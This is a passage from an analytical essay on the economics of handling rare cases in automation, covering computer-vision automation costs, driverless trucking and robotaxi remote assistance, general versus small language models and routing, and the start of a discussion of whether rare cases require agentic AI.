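If every firm builds its own systems, only 10.8% of the pay for these tasks goes to work that is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, mainly because most are too small to earn back the cost.

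Sharing the cost reverses the result. If the whole economy used one system for each task, tasks that make up 99.6% of the pay for visual work would be worth automating at least partly, and 95.8% fully. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best outcome in the long run, but their figures support this only when firms can't share systems widely. In every scenario, the tasks worth automating account for less than 4% of all US pay, because most work isn't visual.

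Comparing occupations gives more direct evidence about rare cases. If firms in the same industry group shared systems, software could take over 24% of the working time of airport security screeners, whose tasks involve at most 15 categories each. Nearly all of that would be through full automation. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with more than 250 categories each. Software could take over less than half of that time and could not fully automate either task.

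### What computer vision shows about other fields

The study gives good evidence that accuracy gets more expensive as it rises, at least when a company fine-tunes a fairly small vision model. That supports the argument against patching rare cases one at a time, but the experiments didn't include a long tail. The researchers gave the model the same number of examples of every category and tested it on categories it had trained on. A real deployer would have thousands of examples of some cases and none of others, so it would probably pay more than the curve suggests to reach the same accuracy on the rare ones.

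The economic model also treats all errors as equally costly and sets the target error rate at that of a typical worker. These assumptions may suit factory inspection for scratches, but they suit a self-driving car less well, because some of its mistakes can kill and the public may expect it to be safer than a human driver.

Li and colleagues argue that the same logic applies to language models, but they haven't tested it there. Customer requests don't come from a fixed list of categories, and an agent that works through several steps can go wrong at any of them. The costs also differ, because a company that rents a language model doesn't pay to train it and can sometimes fix a rare case by adding a sentence to the model's instructions.

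The researchers also left out very large models. They say that at reasonable levels of complexity such models would "trivially achieve full automation" of the tasks in the study, and that most industrial tasks are too simple to need them. Their figures therefore show what it costs to keep improving a specialised model, but not whether a general one would be cheaper.

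## Staying narrow with restricted domains and human help

A deployer that can't afford to patch every rare case can still keep its system narrow by leaving some cases out of the operating domain and passing others to a person. It loses business from the excluded cases and pays wages for the human help, and the argument for general and agentic AI only works if those costs are high. Self-driving trucks and taxis are a good test, because companies run both with nobody at the wheel and have published some of the numbers.

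### Setting the limits and noticing them

An operating domain usually combines places and conditions. A truck's domain might be one highway between two depots, by day or night, in dry weather or light rain. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes a standard under which a Level 4 vehicle does all the driving within such limits, without needing anyone ready to take over. The vehicle must also manage its own failures and bring itself to a safe stop.

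The software therefore has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. Some limits are easy to check. A vehicle can compare its position with the edge of its map, and a dispatcher can read the forecast before a trip. Weather that changes on the way is harder to check, because the vehicle has to estimate visibility from its own sensors. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the American Southwest, had to prepare for dust storms. Trucking Dive reports that the trucks slow down in a dust storm and, if necessary, pull over or leave the highway.

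The hardest limits to detect are those the engineers didn't foresee. A vehicle can detect fog with a sensor, but for unforeseen situations it has to rely on signs of uncertainty in its software, such as an object it can't classify with confidence. Those signs are absent when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, so a restricted domain makes unforeseen cases less frequent but doesn't eliminate them.

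When a vehicle does notice a problem, the usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, typically a stop at the side of the road. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora replied that if nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Motional, a robotaxi company, said it may send out a field crew when remote staff can't solve the problem.

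Stopping lets engineers deal with the long tail by perfecting one manoeuvre instead of a response to every rare case, much like Wentworth's backup rule "don't hit things". But the car needs somewhere to stop. Most highways have a shoulder, while busy city streets often have no free space, and a car that stops in its lane creates a rare case for everyone behind it.

### Driverless trucks on fixed routes

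Aurora started driverless commercial runs in Texas in spring 2025. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) lists its routes as of February 2026: Dallas–Houston, Fort Worth–El Paso, El Paso–Phoenix, Fort Worth–Phoenix and Laredo–Dallas. Aurora counts each direction as a separate route, for a total of ten. Its *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) adds Dallas–Oklahoma City, bringing the total to 12, although trucks there were still supervised in May. Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) reports that the company had driven 440,000 driverless miles by June.

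Fixed routes save a lot of engineering. According to Aurora's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026), a new route requires a detailed map and the driving skills for its conditions. Most of the skills carry over because American interstates are much alike, and software now draws parts of the map with little human help. Aurora approved driverless runs between Dallas and Laredo within six weeks of the first supervised ones.

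A deployer that chooses its routes can choose profitable ones. The Fort Worth–Phoenix run is over 1,000 miles, much farther than a human driver can legally go without a long rest. Aurora's trucks for the haulier Werner average more than 4,000 miles a week. For another customer, Detmar, Aurora plans to carry sand along a single 60-mile route for more than 20 hours a day, and it expects this very narrow job to double Detmar's capacity.

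The limits cost revenue, though. Bad weather constrained Aurora's driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025. The company expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, or $400,000 each. If weather kept each truck parked 40% of the time, the loss would be $160,000 per truck a year, or $32 million for 200 trucks and $3.2 billion for 20,000. These figures are ceilings, and the actual losses are probably lower because a load that waits out a storm may still earn its fee.

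Aurora spent $195 million on research and development in the first quarter of 2026, only part of it on weather. Even so, the weather work would be hard to fund with revenue from 200 trucks but easy with revenue from 20,000. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in computer vision, where a system too expensive for one firm became worthwhile once many firms shared it.

Who bears the loss depends on the contract. Aurora aims to charge over $2 a mile when it runs the truck itself, and over $0.85 when the customer owns the truck and subscribes to the driving software, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Aurora plans to start moving customers to subscriptions in 2027. A subscription would earn it about $190,000 a year per truck at 225,000 miles a year, the figure it gives for the Werner trucks. With 40% downtime, Aurora would lose at most $77,000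 of that, and the customer would bear the rest of the loss.

Aurora has widened its domain one condition at a time. It added night driving in July 2025. Aurora's *3Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company had to validate the trucks' behaviour in dust storms before it could open the Fort Worth–El Paso route. By February 2026 it had added rain, fog and heavy wind, and in May it was working on more severe rain and the full range of complex roadworks. Each addition is a patch, but it covers a large group of cases. Aurora expected the dust-storm work to help on the way to Phoenix too, so it did not have to repeat the work for each new road.

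Deployers have a strong incentive to keep widening their domains. Aurora put its potential market at 3.6 billion vehicle miles with the routes it was opening in February, about 6% of the 60 billion it hopes for by 2028 if it can include California. Some of the remaining limits are legal. In August 2026, Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

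Aurora's figures come from letters that encourage people to buy its shares. The company took in $1 million in the first quarter of 2026 and lost $223 million. Its early driverless trucks carried an observer at a partner's request, so they did not yet save the cost of a person in the cab. The trucks it put into service at the end of July are meant to run without an observer. Fixed routes have made driverless trucking possible, but nobody has yet made a profit from it on this scale.

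### How remote assistance works

Suppose a Waymo taxi comes up behind a van unloading in its lane. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the car sends a request for help, which it may do even when it could confidently go on alone. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification. Meanwhile, the car stays in control and keeps working on the problem, and in the vast majority of cases it finds the answer before the agent does.

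If it doesn't, the agent looks at the scene and answers a question or suggests a path around the van. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors currently detect, then follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo cites a video in which a car holds back because a cyclist is about to enter the suggested path. The agent then returns to the pool and takes a request from another car. On average, advice arrives within seconds of the request.

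Other companies give their remote staff different levels of authority. When a May Mobility vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour, a remote agent can approve it. Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves as a last resort. The table combines the companies' replies with the signal delays that Senator Edward J. Markey's staff collected for *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

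| Company | What remote staff can do | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve manoeuvres | 100–140; at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 back to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
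| Waymo | Give advice; in rare cases, move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Markey's office argues that the variation between companies is a safety problem, because each has in effect chosen its own limit on delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That matters most for Tesla, although a car at 10 mph travels only about 1.3 metres in that time. When the car drives itself and a person only advises it, a tenth of a second is short compared with the seconds the person needs to look and answer. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified how long a delay in giving advice would be dangerous.

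Wrong advice is a more serious problem. All seven companies assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous suggestions. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2026) describes a case in which a vehicle did not. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first oncoming vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled its software over problems with school buses the month before.

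A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist because it can detect the cyclist. When it asks a question because it doesn't know the answer, it has much less information for checking the reply. Letting the car refuse advice therefore protects people better from a badly drawn path than from a wrong answer. A deployer could have a second person confirm any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus, but that would take more staff and time.

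Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or had a slow connection. About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to use staff abroad. But this agent was in Michigan and the car had already stopped, so neither distance nor a short delay looks like a good explanation. The NTSB has made only preliminary findings and has not yet determined the cause.

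### How many people a fleet needs

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the best public figures on staffing. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Each week the vehicles drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 agent-hours a week, which is about one agent-hour for every 340 miles, or 1.8 minutes of on-duty time per ride.

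Waymo's cars cover about ten miles per ride, including the miles they drive empty. At an assumed average of 15 mph, a human taxi driver would spend 40 minutes on each ride. Remote staff spend less than a twentieth of that time. If they cost $30 an hour, remote assistance would add about 88 cents to each ride. Waymo also pays for mechanics, cleaners and recovery crews, but the low cost of remote assistance is still strong evidence against the premise that handing rare cases to people always costs too much.

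Staffing does not show how often people intervene, because agents spend some of their time waiting and some on work unrelated to driving, such as checking whether a car is clean or dealing with the police after a crash. If each request took 30 seconds and all 70 agents were always busy, they would answer 8,400 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drives. The true rate could be a hundred times lower with the same staffing.

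All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said only that requests per mile had fallen materially. Motional came closest to answering, saying that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles and that better software has since cut that share to about 6%. But these are shares of all interactions, so the total may not have fallen.

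A deployer that does know its own request rate can work out its staffing from

average number of busy agents = *N* × *r* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of vehicles, *r* is the number of requests each one makes per hour and *h* is the handling time in hours. If 3,000 vehicles each make one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, 25 agents are busy on average.

The deployer needs some spare staff because requests bunch up by chance. If requests are independent, the number in progress follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of 25, the standard deviation is 5, and more than 40 requests would be in progress only about 0.2% of the time. A fleet four times as large would average 100 requests, with a standard deviation of only 10. The spare staff needed therefore grows more slowly than the fleet, and human fallback should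 get cheaper per vehicle as a company expands.

### When many vehicles need help at once

That calculation fails when one event disrupts many cars at once, as the San Francisco power cut did. A fire at an electrical substation on December 20, 2025 cut power to about 30% of the city. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Describing these as stoppages rather than stalled cars is probably more exact, since one car can stop several times.

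An invented example shows how quickly such a queue builds. Suppose 1,000 cars are in the dark area and each needs a 30-second check after every five minutes of driving. The company would need about 91 agents to answer without delay. With only 45, each car would wait an average of 5.6 minutes per check and spend more time stopped than moving. With 500 cars, the same 45 agents could nearly keep up, and the wait would fall to seconds.

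The stalled cars also held up emergency responders. Waymo's representative told the state regulator that this happened in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). SFCTA counts at least three vehicles that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

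Waymo's phone line for emergency crews backed up as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

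Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The arithmetic supports his view, since a fleet with the same software and more staff would have kept moving. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points to another weakness. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and remote staff may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent, because someone has to decide which car moves first.

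Several remedies follow from the staffing formula. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces *N* by making fewer robotaxis available when those staff have too much to do. It can also call in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had begun to sort problems by priority, but it would not disclose its ratio of remote staff to vehicles or when it would have more capacity. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the outage highlighted the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

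Waymo's software update after the power cut acts on *r*. Waymo said it added the confirmation checks during its early deployment "out of an abundance of caution". They were manageable at first but became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. The update required no general model, but it moved decisions from people to the cars. Deployers will be tempted to do the same whenever approvals pile up, and the case for doing so is strongest when, as here, people were mostly confirming what the car already planned to do.

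### Keeping people in practice

Human fallback also depends on people who can still do the difficult part of the job. A person who mostly approves a machine's work gets less practice at doing it, which is the worry that a commenter on *Value of the Long Tail* raised about operators who rarely take over. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, turns the worry into a formula. To keep their skill constant, people must work through at least this share of cases themselves instead of just approving the AI's answer:

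*h*_min = γ / (φπ + γ).

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ can be read as how fast people learn from failures, and γ as how fast unused skill fades. If people work through a share *h* of cases, they gain skill at a rate of φπ*h* and lose it at a rate of γ(1 − *h*). Setting the two rates equal gives the formula for *h*_min.

As the AI gets more reliable, π falls and *h*_min rises, so people must do more of the work by hand to remain able to catch its mistakes. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox. He estimates that radiologists, whose AI fails 10% of the time, must work through 92% of cases by hand, while software developers, whose AI fails 30% of the time, need only 75%. The two professions also differ in the other constants, so the failure rate does not explain the whole gap. With the radiologists' constants, an AI that fails 1% of the time would require them to work through 99% of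 cases by hand, which would leave little reason to buy it.

The result depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. A radiologist surely learns something from reading an ordinary scan, too. If people gain skill at a rate of φ₀ from every case they work through, the formula becomes

*h*_min = γ / (φ₀ + φπ + γ).

If φ₀ equals γ, the share of cases that people have to work through rises as the AI's failures become rarer, but it never exceeds half.

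Earlier research established that skills fade without use, but there is less evidence that working with AI has this effect. Bauer cites a study of experienced doctors who examine the bowel by colonoscopy. After they had worked with an AI that helps spot growths, they found growths in 22.4% of their unaided examinations, down from 28.4% before. Other researchers dispute whether the AI caused the drop, and the paper has since needed a correction.

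Remote agents get more practice with rare problems than a driver who supervises one car. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes roughly 290 people on 40-hour weeks. If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles needs help with a given problem once a year, each of those people would handle it about ten times a year, while the lone driver would face it once. Companies can also create practice through training. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months, and May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations. The paradox assumes that people get practice only when the AI fails. Such training removes that assumption, though it can only rehearse situations that somebody has already met or imagined. It also takes fairly little staff time. If Waymo's agents spent one hour in 20 on simulations, the staffed time per ride would rise from about 1.8 minutes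 to 1.9.

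## When one general model is cheaper than many fixes

Human help costs Waymo little because its remote staff can usually respond to a car's request for help within seconds. A company whose staff need ten minutes for each unusual request pays much more, and it may get too few requests of any one kind to justify building a separate fix. It could send all its rare cases to a single general model instead. Whether that saves money depends more on how much the model's mistakes cost the company than on the model's price.

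### Why a general model can handle unfamiliar cases

A case that is rare for one deployer can be common in the world as a whole. Suppose a furniture shop hears once in five years from someone who wants to return a sofa ordered by a parent who has since died. No developer would write a rule for that or collect examples of it. But a large language model is first trained on broad data, a stage called pretraining. That data probably includes legal guides, advice columns and the policies of many other shops, so it is likely to cover the problem.

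A model can also reuse what it learned on one task for another, which researchers call transfer learning. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes research that starts with models trained on ImageNet, a database of more than 14 million labelled images in over 20,000 categories, and customises them for particular jobs. A model that can already recognise textures and outlines needs fewer pictures of cracked tiles to learn to spot them than one trained from scratch.

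Language models can do a task from a description alone. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) tested this on relation extraction, which means finding how the people and things in a text are connected, such as who founded which company. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a list of the possible relations but no worked examples. The models averaged 0.693 and 0.662 across seven datasets on F1, a score that reaches 1 when a system finds every relation and reports no false ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. Deployers can use this ability for situations that have never come up, because they can describe those situations before they have any examples.

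The last advantage is that millions of customers share the cost of developing a general model, and each pays only for what it uses, usually by the token (a word or part of a word).

### Fixed costs and rare cases

Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Scale*, built an economic model in which each task has its own fixed cost of automation, such as the cost of training or fine-tuning an AI model for it. That cost stays the same however often a firm does the task. In a simplified version, if a system has a fixed cost of *K* a year and a running cost of *m* per case, and a person costs *w* per case, automation pays when the number of cases a year, *Q*, satisfies

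*Q* > *K* / (*w* − *m*).

Thompson, who co-wrote the paper, and Damian Saccocio compare a bread factory with a corner bakery in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026). Both might want a camera system that spots spoiled ingredients. If the system cost $200,000 a year and saved half a cent per loaf (both figures are invented), it would break even at 40 million loaves a year. The factory bakes more than 70 million, so it should buy the system. A bakery that made 100,000 loaves a year would save $500.

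Lashkari and colleagues estimated the costs of computer vision from a fine-tuning experiment and fitted their model to American data from 2023. Scale accounted for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over workers. They expect cheaper computing to bring automation to 23% of firms by 2035, but those firms would account for 60% of employment.

The paper's logic also applies to rare cases, although they are not its subject. Each kind of rare case is a task with a very small *Q*, so even a huge company is in the corner bakery's position when a request comes in 25 times a year. A general model lets the company pay one fixed cost to cover thousands of these tasks.

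That cost can still be substantial. Thompson says companies can start using a general model, paying by the token, for much less than they would spend on their own vision system. But MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms’ automation efforts worth the investment* reports that AI models usually need a lot of customisation. Somebody has to connect the model to the company's records, write its instructions, test it and monitor it.

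### An invented example

Suppose a company receives a million requests a year. Its narrow system handles 900,000, and staff handle the 100,000 rare cases that remain at $6 each, or $600,000 a year.

The company's engineers think they could cover half the rare cases with 2,000 fixes at $5,000 each. The fixes would cost $10 million and save $300,000 a year, so they would take about 33 years to pay for themselves. The average fix would handle 25 cases a year and save $150. But a fix for a request that comes in 1,000 times a year would save $6,000 a year and pay for itself in ten months, so the company should still patch requests that common.

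A general model would cost $150,000 a year to connect, test and monitor, plus $0.50 per case. It would resolve 60% of the rare cases and pass the rest to staff. It would get 1% of its resolutions wrong, or 600 a year.

| Yearly cost | If an error costs $100 | If an error costs $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting, testing and monitoring | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Model fees for 100,000 cases | $50,000 | $50,000 |
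| Staff for the 40,000 cases passed on | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| 600 errors | $60,000 | $180,000 |
| **Total with the general model** | **$500,000** | **$620,000** |
| **Total with staff only** | **$600,000** | **$600,000** |

At the same error rate, the model saves $100,000 a year in one column and loses $20,000 a year in the other. It breaks even at $267 per error.

More generally, the model saves money when

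*s*(*w* − *eL*) > *c* + *F*/*N*.

Here *s* is the share of cases the model resolves, *w* the cost of having staff handle a case, *e* the error rate, *L* the cost of an error, *c* the fee per case, *F* the fixed cost and *N* the number of rare cases. The right side is what the company pays per case for the model, $2 in this example. On the left, *w* − *eL* is what the company saves each time the model resolves a case. If each error costs $600, *eL* equals the $6 staff cost, so even a free model would not save the company money.

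The company could have someone check each resolution before it takes effect. If a check costs $2 and catches every error, checking all 60,000 resolutions costs $120,000 and brings the total to $560,000, regardless of what an error would have cost. That is cheaper than leaving errors uncorrected if each one costs $300, but more expensive if each costs $100. If a check costs more than $2.67, it is cheaper to have staff handle all the cases themselves.

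The table also omits the cost of staff mistakes. If staff get 0.5% of cases wrong and each error costs $300, the staff-only option costs $750,000 and the general model costs $680,000. The model is then cheaper even when errors are expensive, so a company should find out how often its own staff are wrong before it rejects a model for being wrong 1% of the time.

A more generous assumption is that the model can identify which 40% of cases to leave alone. Thompson describes research in which experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. The most capable models produced work that was usable without changes about two thirds of the time. If the company's model answered all 100,000 rare requests and got a third wrong, the errors would cost $3.3 million a year, even at $100 each.

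As Thompson points out, a two-thirds success rate could mean that the AI always does well on some tasks and badly on others, or that it succeeds at any given task only some of the time. In the first case, a company can give the AI the kinds of request it handles reliably and leave the rest to staff, but in the second, someone has to check every answer.

### What falling prices change

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test, has fallen about 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach various scores on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.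 The cost falls fastest just after a score is first reached, at a rate of 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

In the example, a 13-fold fall in price would cut the fee per case from 50 cents to about 4 cents, and the yearly fees from $50,000 to less than $4,000. The costs of staff, errors and monitoring would stay the same. If each error costs $300, the total would drop from $620,000 to $574,000, making the general model cheaper than staff. The break-even point would rise from $267 to $344 per error. Further price cuts would make little difference, since even a free model would raise the break-even point only to $350.

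The company could also get a better model for the same 50 cents a case. If each error costs $300, halving the error rate would lower the total cost to $530,000, while resolving 80% of cases at the old error rate would lower it to $560,000. If each error costs $100, resolving 80% of cases is cheaper, at $400,000 compared with $470,000 for halving the error rate.

Other estimates of the price fall are much smaller. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 posted prices with 4,605 benchmark scores from January 2025 to July 2026. The price per token for a given level of capability fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Prices for the same models fell only 7% a year. The paper found no clear evidence that the price per completed task fell after adjusting for quality.

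The two studies measure different things. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, so their figure suits a buyer who switches whenever something cheaper comes out. Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale. The measured fall in cost also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

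The disagreement hardly matters to the invented company, because a 40% fall in fees would save it $20,000 a year and a 13-fold fall would save $46,000, out of total costs of $500,000 or more. It would gain more from knowing whether a higher benchmark score means fewer errors on its own requests. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A commenter on their article expected the price of finished work to fall much more slowly, because that price includes retries, checks and the person who signs off.

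In November 2026, Epoch AI also tested six of the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work (*Our latest work*). None met the standard it sets for employees.

### Small models that do one job

A company can use a general model to build a narrow model that replaces it. In distillation, developers have a large model answer many sample requests and then train a small model on the answers. The small model costs much less to run. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) used this approach for a specialised job with about 10,000 queries a day. The researchers estimated the yearly cost at $8,400 for their small model and about $2.19 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

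That comparison may soon be out of date. If the cost of GPT-4o's level of performance fell at Epoch AI's rate, the $2.19 million would fall to about $13,000 in two years, removing much of the reason to build the small model. The saving is also small where queries are already cheap. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) reports that 10,000 medical cases a year cost $72 with its small system and $110 to $128 with two general models. The paper calls this difference material, but it is at most $56 a year, which is negligible next to the cost of a single wrong diagnosis.

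Small models can also be more accurate. In the relation extraction experiment, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 0.821 and beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all seven datasets. None of the models was given worked examples during the test, but the small model had already been trained on the task, while the large models had only the list of relations. The result is good evidence for using small models on common requests, where a deployer has plenty of examples.

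Rare cases provide few training examples. *Trained Miniatures* (2025) cites research in which small models needed between 10 and 1,000 labelled samples, on average, to match larger general models at classifying text. A request that comes in 25 times a year would supply 10 samples in about five months, but 1,000 would take 40 years. Distillation gets around this only if a person anticipates the rare request or the large model generates it, so that the training data includes it.

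Training has become cheap. *Performance Trade-offs of Optimizing Small Language Models for E-Commerce* (2025) describes a method called LoRA, which freezes a model's original parameters and trains pairs of much thinner matrices whose product is added to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, using a pair eight wide cuts the numbers to train from 16.8 million to 65,536. This lowers *K*, the fixed cost of each narrow system, so narrow systems now make sense for less common tasks. People still have to spend time collecting and checking the examples.

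Small models also do well at using software tools. In *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), Amazon researchers fine-tuned a model with 350 million parameters, which passed 77.55% of the tests on a benchmark called ToolBench. ChatGPT passed 26%, but the version tested was much older than those companies can buy now. *Exstill* (2026) describes a newer result on the same benchmark, where a model with 8 billion parameters beat one with 402 billion. It also cites a 2025 estimate that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three open systems for building agents, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost per call. The general model would still handle the other 30–60%.

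### Sending only the hard cases to the large model

Instead of using one model for everything, most deployers can use routing, in which software sends easy requests to a cheap system and hard ones to an expensive model. The invented company already does this and pays $50,000 in fees. It would pay $500,000 if it sent all one million requests to the general model.

The router has to recognise the hard cases, though. Suppose it leaves 2% of the rare requests with the narrow system, which gets them all wrong. Those 2,000 errors are more than three times as many as the general model makes, and at $100 each they cost $200,000 a year. If the general model would have handled the missed requests correctly and is as good as the narrow system on common ones, routing stops saving money once the router misses 4.5% of the rare requests.

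Falling token prices make routing less attractive. After a 13-fold fall, routing would save the company only about $35,000 a year in fees, and if the router missed more than 0.35% of the rare cases, the company would do better to send everything to the general model. Cheap tokens therefore push deployers toward general models even for requests that a narrow system handles well. A deployer may still have other reasons to keep the narrow system, such as speed or predictable behaviour.

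Routing is common. a16z wrote in 2025 that many leading AI app companies send some of their queries to cheaper models, although it was defending those companies' profit margins. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) calculated that a perfect router choosing among the strongest models on 14 benchmarks would score 2.4 points more than the best single model. A router that picked the cheapest model within a point of the best would cost only 5% less than the perfect router. But these routers choose among expensive models, and the savings can be far larger when most requests are easy enough for a small model.

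### Failures that are hard to list in advance

General models have rare failures of their own. A system that sorts parcels into 15 categories can mistake one category for another in 210 ways (15 × 14), and an engineer could list them all and estimate the cost of each. A model that answers customers in its own words might promise a refund the company doesn't owe, misstate the law or reveal someone else's address. Nobody can list every error it could make, and a wrong answer may read as fluently as a right one.

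The company can measure the average error rate cheaply by having staff review 1,000 of the model's resolutions for $6,000. They would find about ten errors if the true rate were 1% and about 20 if it were 2%, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. But suppose one of the 60,000 resolutions each year causes a loss of $200,000. The review would miss that case 98% of the time, and the loss would raise the yearly cost from $500,000 to $700,000, well above the cost of using staff alone.

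A review also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall but still fail on requests that the old one handled well. Because many companies rent the same few models, a new fault can affect them all at once, and they may all need extra staff on the same day.

The company can protect itself by limiting how much each mistake can cost, even if it doesn't find every fault. For example, it could let the model approve refunds of up to $200 and require a person to approve anything larger. If that rule kept every error below $267, the general model, at its current error rate, would be cheaper than staff. But a refund limit doesn't protect against leaked addresses or bad legal advice, so the company would also need to control which records the model can read and what it can tell customers.

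## Whether covering rare cases requires an agent

A general model may recognise a rare case that no narrow fix covers, but someone or something still has to deal with it. For example, if a customer wants to return a sofa ordered by a parent who has since died, handling the return means finding the order under the parent's name, checking that the customer may act for the estate, booking a collection and refunding a card that the bank may have closed. The argument for agentic AI is that such cases require an agent, because nobody can write out the steps for a situation nobody foresaw.

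Some rare cases need very little after recognition. Ordinary driving software can plan a way around a burning vehicle, but the sofa needs more.

### What resolving a case can demand

The table compares three ways to handle an unusual case. A fixed procedure is a set of steps that developers wrote in advance. An adviser is a general model that only produces text for a person to read.

| Demand | Fixed procedure | Adviser | Agent |
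|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering missing information | Yes, if developers knew what to ask for | Names what is missing; a person finds it | Yes, and can change its search as it learns more |
| Trying something and checking the result | Yes, for tests written in advance | Suggests a test and interprets the result | Yes, if a failed attempt does no lasting harm |
| Recovering from a failed step | Only from failures someone listed, or by stopping | Suggests what a person should do next | Yes, if it notices the failure |
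| Using several tools | Yes, in a set order | Suggests an order; a person uses the tools | Yes, in an order it chooses |
| Departing from the script | No, except to hand over the case | Recommends a departure; a person decides | Yes, within its authority |

Fixed procedures can handle more rare cases than you would expect from the table, because an unusual case often consists of ordinary steps. For example, a refund to a closed card fails the same way whatever the reason for the return, so one written rule ("if the card payment fails, send a cheque") helps with many kinds of rare case.

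A person working with an adviser can meet every demand, so no demand strictly requires an agent, though an agent does save the person's time. If staff cost $6 per case and an adviser halves the time they need, the deployer saves $3 without connecting the model to anything. An agent that resolved the case alone would save at most another $3, minus the cost of its mistakes.

The adviser does worse when a case takes many short rounds of trial and error. A technician who has to type in 40 suggested commands and paste back 40 results may take longer than they would have without help.

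### Branwen's economic claim

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gives the best-known argument that tools will lose out to agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool AI, in this sense, only supplies information, and people approve and carry out every action. The essay makes an economic claim and a separate claim about learning. The economic one runs roughly as follows:

1. People want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver would rather arrive without driving than get good directions.
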